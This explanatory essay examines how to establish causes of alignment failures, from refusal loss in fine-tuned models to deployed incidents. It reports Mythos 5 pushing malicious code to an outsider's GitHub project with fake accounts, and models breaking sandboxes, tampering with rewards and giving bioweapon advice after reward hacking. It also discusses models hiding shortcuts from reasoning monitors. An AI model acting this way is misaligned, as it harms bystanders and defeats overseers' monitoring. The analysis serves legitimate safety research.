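Some of the six explanations may describe different parts of the same process rather than compete. A large early step could follow a gradient that conflicts with refusal, change how the model responds to a harmful request, and make it begin its reply with "Sure". Its behaviour would then be closer to the pretrained model's. In that case, the optimiser explanation describes the size of the step, and gradient conflict describes its direction. Output routing describes the change inside the model, the early tokens are the first visible result of that change, and elasticity describes where the model ends up.

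In a study by Cao and colleagues, the same evidence supports two explanations. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight aligned models, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before, even in models that had mostly stopped refusing. At the last position before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original value in models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others.

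One would expect this if the model still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on them, although a probe can't show that the model uses the information. But the model produces its first token from the last position before the answer, so the early-token explanation fits equally well. The result does count against a narrower version of the routing account, in which the fault lies only in the last layers, because in five of the eight models the change was already visible halfway through the network.

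Researchers can test whether two explanations describe the same process by intervening on the cause that one proposes and measuring the cause that the other proposes. Suppose removing gradient conflict preserves both refusal and the separation that Cao and colleagues measured, and restoring that separation in a damaged model brings back refusal. Conflict and routing are then probably parts of one causal chain. If removing conflict preserves refusal but the separation still shrinks, the routing account is wrong about what mediates the loss of refusal.

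Explanations can also account for different results. Optimiser settings may explain why one run on Dolly lost more of its refusal behaviour than another, while gradient conflict explains why Dolly does more damage than ORCA under the same settings. Researchers have to choose between two explanations only when both account for the same difference in different ways.

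## Does an explanation confirmed in small experiments cover a deployed model?

Suppose researchers ran all these experiments on one small Llama model and found that large early training steps had made it stop refusing harmful requests. A company whose chatbot has started to answer such requests would then know one possible cause, but not whether it was the cause in its own chatbot.

Philosophers distinguish general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from singular ones, such as "smoking caused this man's lung cancer". The singular claim can be false even if the man smoked, because people who never smoked also get lung cancer.

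### From a kind of failure to one failure

General evidence does give investigators a starting estimate. Suppose 60 of 100 test models lose refusal after a certain kind of training, and 20 of 100 similar models lose it without that training. At most 20 of the 60 would have failed anyway. For a failed model picked at random from the first group, the probability that it would have kept refusing without the training is therefore at least

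$$\frac{0.60-0.20}{0.60}\approx 67\%$$

Pearl calls this the probability of necessity. It is higher than 67% if the training also protects some models that would otherwise have failed. But a deployed model is not a random pick from a set of test models, so investigators also need evidence from that model's own history.

To apply the explanation to a deployed model, investigators have to show that the suspected cause was present in its training, and in a sufficient amount. When He et al. broke a model's refusal of harmful requests by training it on numbered lists, every training example was a list. A few hundred lists among a million examples would be much weaker grounds for blaming the lists.

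Investigators also need evidence that the intermediate steps occurred. Suppose one stage of training destroyed a model's refusal behavior, and a later stage used a learning rate high enough to have destroyed it anyway. The learning rate did not cause the failure, because the refusal behavior was already gone. But the model would have failed even without the first stage, so asking what would have happened without it would wrongly suggest that it was not the cause. A checkpoint from between the two stages would show which one destroyed the behavior.

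The last task is to rule out other causes that could have produced the failure on their own. A deployed chatbot consists of a model, standing instructions and often a filter that blocks dangerous answers. If the company removed the filter in the week that harmful answers appeared, the change in the model's parameters may not have contributed. Running the old and new parameters with the same instructions and filter would show whether it did.

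### What has to carry over

A small experiment supports a claim about a deployed model only if the differences between them don't change the effect, or change it in a known way. Suppose that training on lists raises the attack success rate (ASR) by 40 points in models whose refusals all begin alike, and by 10 points in models with varied refusals. If 80% of the test models have uniform refusals, the average effect is 34 points, but a deployed model with varied refusals should lose only 10. In Pearl's notation, with a star for the new setting, the adjustment is

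$$P^*(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_z P(Y\mid do(X=x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

where $z$ is the kind of refusal. The formula works only if $z$ includes every difference that alters the effect, and nobody has such a list for language models.

Deployed models differ from those in small experiments most obviously in size, but differences in training method may matter more. Most of the experiments on refusal used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward determines which become more probable. If the model begins an answer with "Sure" 1% of the time, supervised training can raise the probability of that word in every example, whereas reinforcement learning can reward it only in the 1% of answers where it occurs. An explanation based on large gradients at improbable first words therefore may not apply to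 reinforcement learning at all.

Small experiments and deployed models also differ in their training data. Researchers often fine-tune on a hundred examples of one kind, while a developer mixes many tasks and may add more safety training afterward, which could repair the damage. Existing results give little reason to assume that such differences don't matter. Emergent misalignment appeared consistently in 2 of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models, the same dialogue summaries damaged Llama far more than Gemma, and Nadaf's results on the persona subspace come from a single model.

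Researchers can test whether an effect is invariant by repeating the experiment at several sizes within one model family and then in other families. Suppose the effect is 40 points at 1 billion parameters, 30 at 3 billion, 20 at 10 billion and 10 at 30 billion. The average of 25 points would be a poor forecast for a model with 100 billion parameters, where the trend suggests almost no effect. Researchers should use the trend to make their forecast before they train the larger model. They should also measure the proposed mediator at each size, because refusal can fall by the same amount in two models through different mechanisms.

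If an effect appears in all of five randomly chosen model families, it could still be absent from up to 45% of families, at 95% confidence. Researchers test the families whose parameters they can download rather than a random sample. Several models from one developer may also share data and methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests.

### When a developer changes training by mistake

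Developers can sometimes study a cause at full scale because they introduced it by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations led the company to train on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide how it actually reasons. The post gives no measurements of the effect, but a hypothetical case shows what such measurements could establish.

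Suppose a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applies to what a model writes in its reasoning. Afterwards the model mentions 60% fewer shortcuts, and the share of its shortcuts that it doesn't mention has risen from 10% to 40%. If the number of tasks stayed the same, the figures for every 100 shortcuts before the penalty are:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Share not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
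| Before | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| After, if only mentioned shortcuts had become rarer | 36 | 10 | 22% |
| After, in this example | 36 | 24 | 40% |

The model took 60 shortcuts instead of 100, so the unmentioned share would have risen to about 22% even if the number of unmentioned shortcuts had not changed. The share rose further because the model took more unmentioned shortcuts than before. Total shortcuts fell by 40%, but someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a fall of 60%.

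This would be unusually good evidence for a claim about one particular case, because the developer would know that the cause was present, and the result is what one would expect from it. A penalty on mentioning shortcuts should reduce the mentions, whether or not the model takes fewer shortcuts.

How close it would come to controlled retraining depends on where the 10% came from. The best source would be a parallel run from the same checkpoint, with the same tasks and the penalty applied only to what the model did. If the figure came from earlier in the same run, the ordinary training in between could also explain the difference, since a model's reasoning can change without being penalized. For example, OpenAI found that reasoning about the model's own situation increased during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. A mistake in training code may also alter more than one setting,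 and a single affected run can't show how much the share varies between seeds.

One could check whether harmless choices, such as which file the model opened first, also disappeared from its reasoning. If they did, the model may just have begun to write less.

Anthropic could compare its affected runs with unaffected ones in this way if the two groups did not also differ in their tasks. If another developer made the same mistake, its runs could show whether the effect also occurs in other models.

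### What replaying an incident can test

Most failures in deployed models do not follow a known accident in training. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real developer's software project during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), after permitted methods failed, the model chose a project on the code-sharing site GitHub whose owner had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the owner to approve it, but the owner never did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without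 its usual cyber safeguards.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with simulated tools. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added evidence that the project's owner was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In separate conversations, they asked it directly about the owner and the limits of the task.

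With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

These are well-controlled interventions, but they intervene on the situation. Let $B(\theta,s)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ attacks in situation $s$. The replays of Mythos 5 measure

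$$B(\theta,s')-B(\theta,s)$$

whereas a claim about training concerns

$$B(\theta',s)-B(\theta,s)$$

where $\theta'$ are the parameters that different training would have produced. Every replay of Mythos 5 used the same parameters. An explicit prohibition therefore makes a large difference to whether this model attacks, and added evidence about the owner made none, but a model with a quite different training history could have given identical results.

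Errors in some of the challenges also mattered. XenoSpectrum reports that the instructions for these challenges mistakenly put the network needed for the solution off limits. In 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack that network anyway. Correcting the instructions might have prevented those attempts, whatever in training had made the model willing to make them.

The replays narrow down what a training explanation has to cover. Mythos 5 correctly identifies the danger when asked but attacks anyway, which doesn't fit the idea that training left it unable to recognise real people as real. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They also suspect that training that favours finishing the task contributed, but call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack information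 about how Anthropic trained the model.

Comparing models brings in differences in training, though not controlled ones. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
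| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement in its newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues can't separate the effect of this training from the effect of the newer models' greater awareness of being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of samples, while the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often.

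For test awareness alone to bring the attack rate down from 60% to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect an alignment test in about 99.5% of samples. This rough estimate assumes that it attacks as often as Mythos 5 when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. A lower rate of suspicion in its written reasoning would be evidence that awareness isn't the whole explanation, but wouldn't rule it out, because a model may detect a test without writing that down. Researchers with access to the activations could try suppressing whatever represents the suspicion and then rerun the challenges.

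Ruling out awareness would still leave every other difference between the two models' training as a possible explanation, so the comparison could show that something in training helped, but not which part.

### A developer's account of a training cause

Anthropic can vary the training, and its August post describes one attempt. The company suspected that the summer's incidents were related to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without really completing it. Its reinforcement learning uses environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and some of these allow or even require cheating. Anthropic trained a model in its large Opus class on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable.

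In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the same security simulations on the model before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as badly. Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking in training can lead models to take long series of harmful actions to succeed at a task.

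This is good evidence for the general claim. The comparison changed the training but kept the same starting model, and the model's size and environments were close to those in real use, so applying the result to a deployed model requires less extrapolation than it would from a small open model. But the misaligned model had also had more reinforcement learning than its earlier version, so intensive training on any hard tasks could have caused part of the change. The missing control is to train the same starting model for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments, which would isolate the effect of being able to cheat.

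The evidence that reward hacking caused the incidents is much weaker. Something like the cause was present, since Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix during a review in the spring, and reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings. But Anthropic does not report how many flawed environments Mythos 5 trained on, or how often it cheated in them. The experiment used only hackable environments, a far larger share than in production. Training separate copies with 0%, 5%, 10% and 50% hackable environments would show whether a realistic share is enough to cause the behavior. Anthropic claims only that its hypothesis is a partial explanation, and thinks the design of the tests also contributed to some of the incidents.

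A smaller episode in the same post comes closer to establishing what caused a failure in one particular model. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, during training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Other training environments did mention one in their prompts, so the habit probably came from them. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the habit, and changed the environments. If the notes did not reappear when training resumed, that would be close to a counterfactual data experiment on the model that had failed. Repeating the three days with the environments unchanged would test whether the habit returns when its supposed cause is present.

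### Causes that come before fine-tuning

Going back three days in training helps only if the cause arose during those days. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on text about AI systems misbehaving contributes to misalignment. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data with different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

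The researchers set the pretraining data themselves, so their result is stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison of finished models from different companies. It also raises a problem for any explanation that starts with fine-tuning. Suppose the same fine-tuning raises misaligned answers from 5% to 40% in a model pretrained on gloomy text about AI, and from 3% to 10% in one pretrained on hopeful text. Fine-tuning is a cause of the failure in both models. Someone who studied only the first would attribute the whole 35-point increase to fine-tuning, although the same fine-tuning adds only 7 points after different pretraining.

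Applying the result to a deployed model is harder. Almost any large collection of internet text includes stories about dangerous AI, so these stories could explain why one model fails and another doesn't only if the amounts differed. If Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 share the same pretraining, that pretraining can't by itself explain the gap between 60% and 0.3%, though it might have made both models easier to misalign. The experiment also used synthetic documents and deliberately over-represented them, and deployed models go through far more training after pretraining than a small research model normally does.

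### What outsiders could check

People outside the companies mostly see what a finished model does. Anthropic agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, after the incidents it disclosed on July 30. Anthropic says it is giving METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. Transcripts are good evidence of the situation the model was in and how it reasoned there. Employees can describe the model's training, but their account can't replace a test of what that training did.

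Access to checkpoints would add a lot of evidence for little extra work. An evaluator could run the same simulated challenges on different checkpoints to find out when the attacks began. If the behaviour appears once and then persists, six tests are enough to place its start among 64 checkpoints, because each test halves the range. Rare behaviour needs more samples per test. The evaluator needs about 60 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack from a model that attacks 5% of the time. The developer could run the tests on its own computers, so the parameters would not have to leave the company.

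An evaluator who knows when the attacks began has less data to examine, and could search that period of training for hackable environments and for traces such as the notes to a reviewer. If the search shows that a suspected cause was absent, the evaluator can reject it. If the cause was present, the developer could restart from the last unaffected checkpoint and repeat that stretch of training twice, once without the suspected environments and once without an equal number of others. If the attacks disappear only in the first run, then the attacks depended on those environments in this model, at least given its pretraining and other earlier training.

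Researchers can do some of this work without a company's permission, because Tice and colleagues have released their models, data and evaluations. Anyone with enough computing power can give the same fine-tuning to models with different pretraining and see which ones fail. This can show whether investigators of a failure like the one in Mythos 5 need to examine stages of training before the last one, though it can't show what went wrong in Mythos 5 itself.
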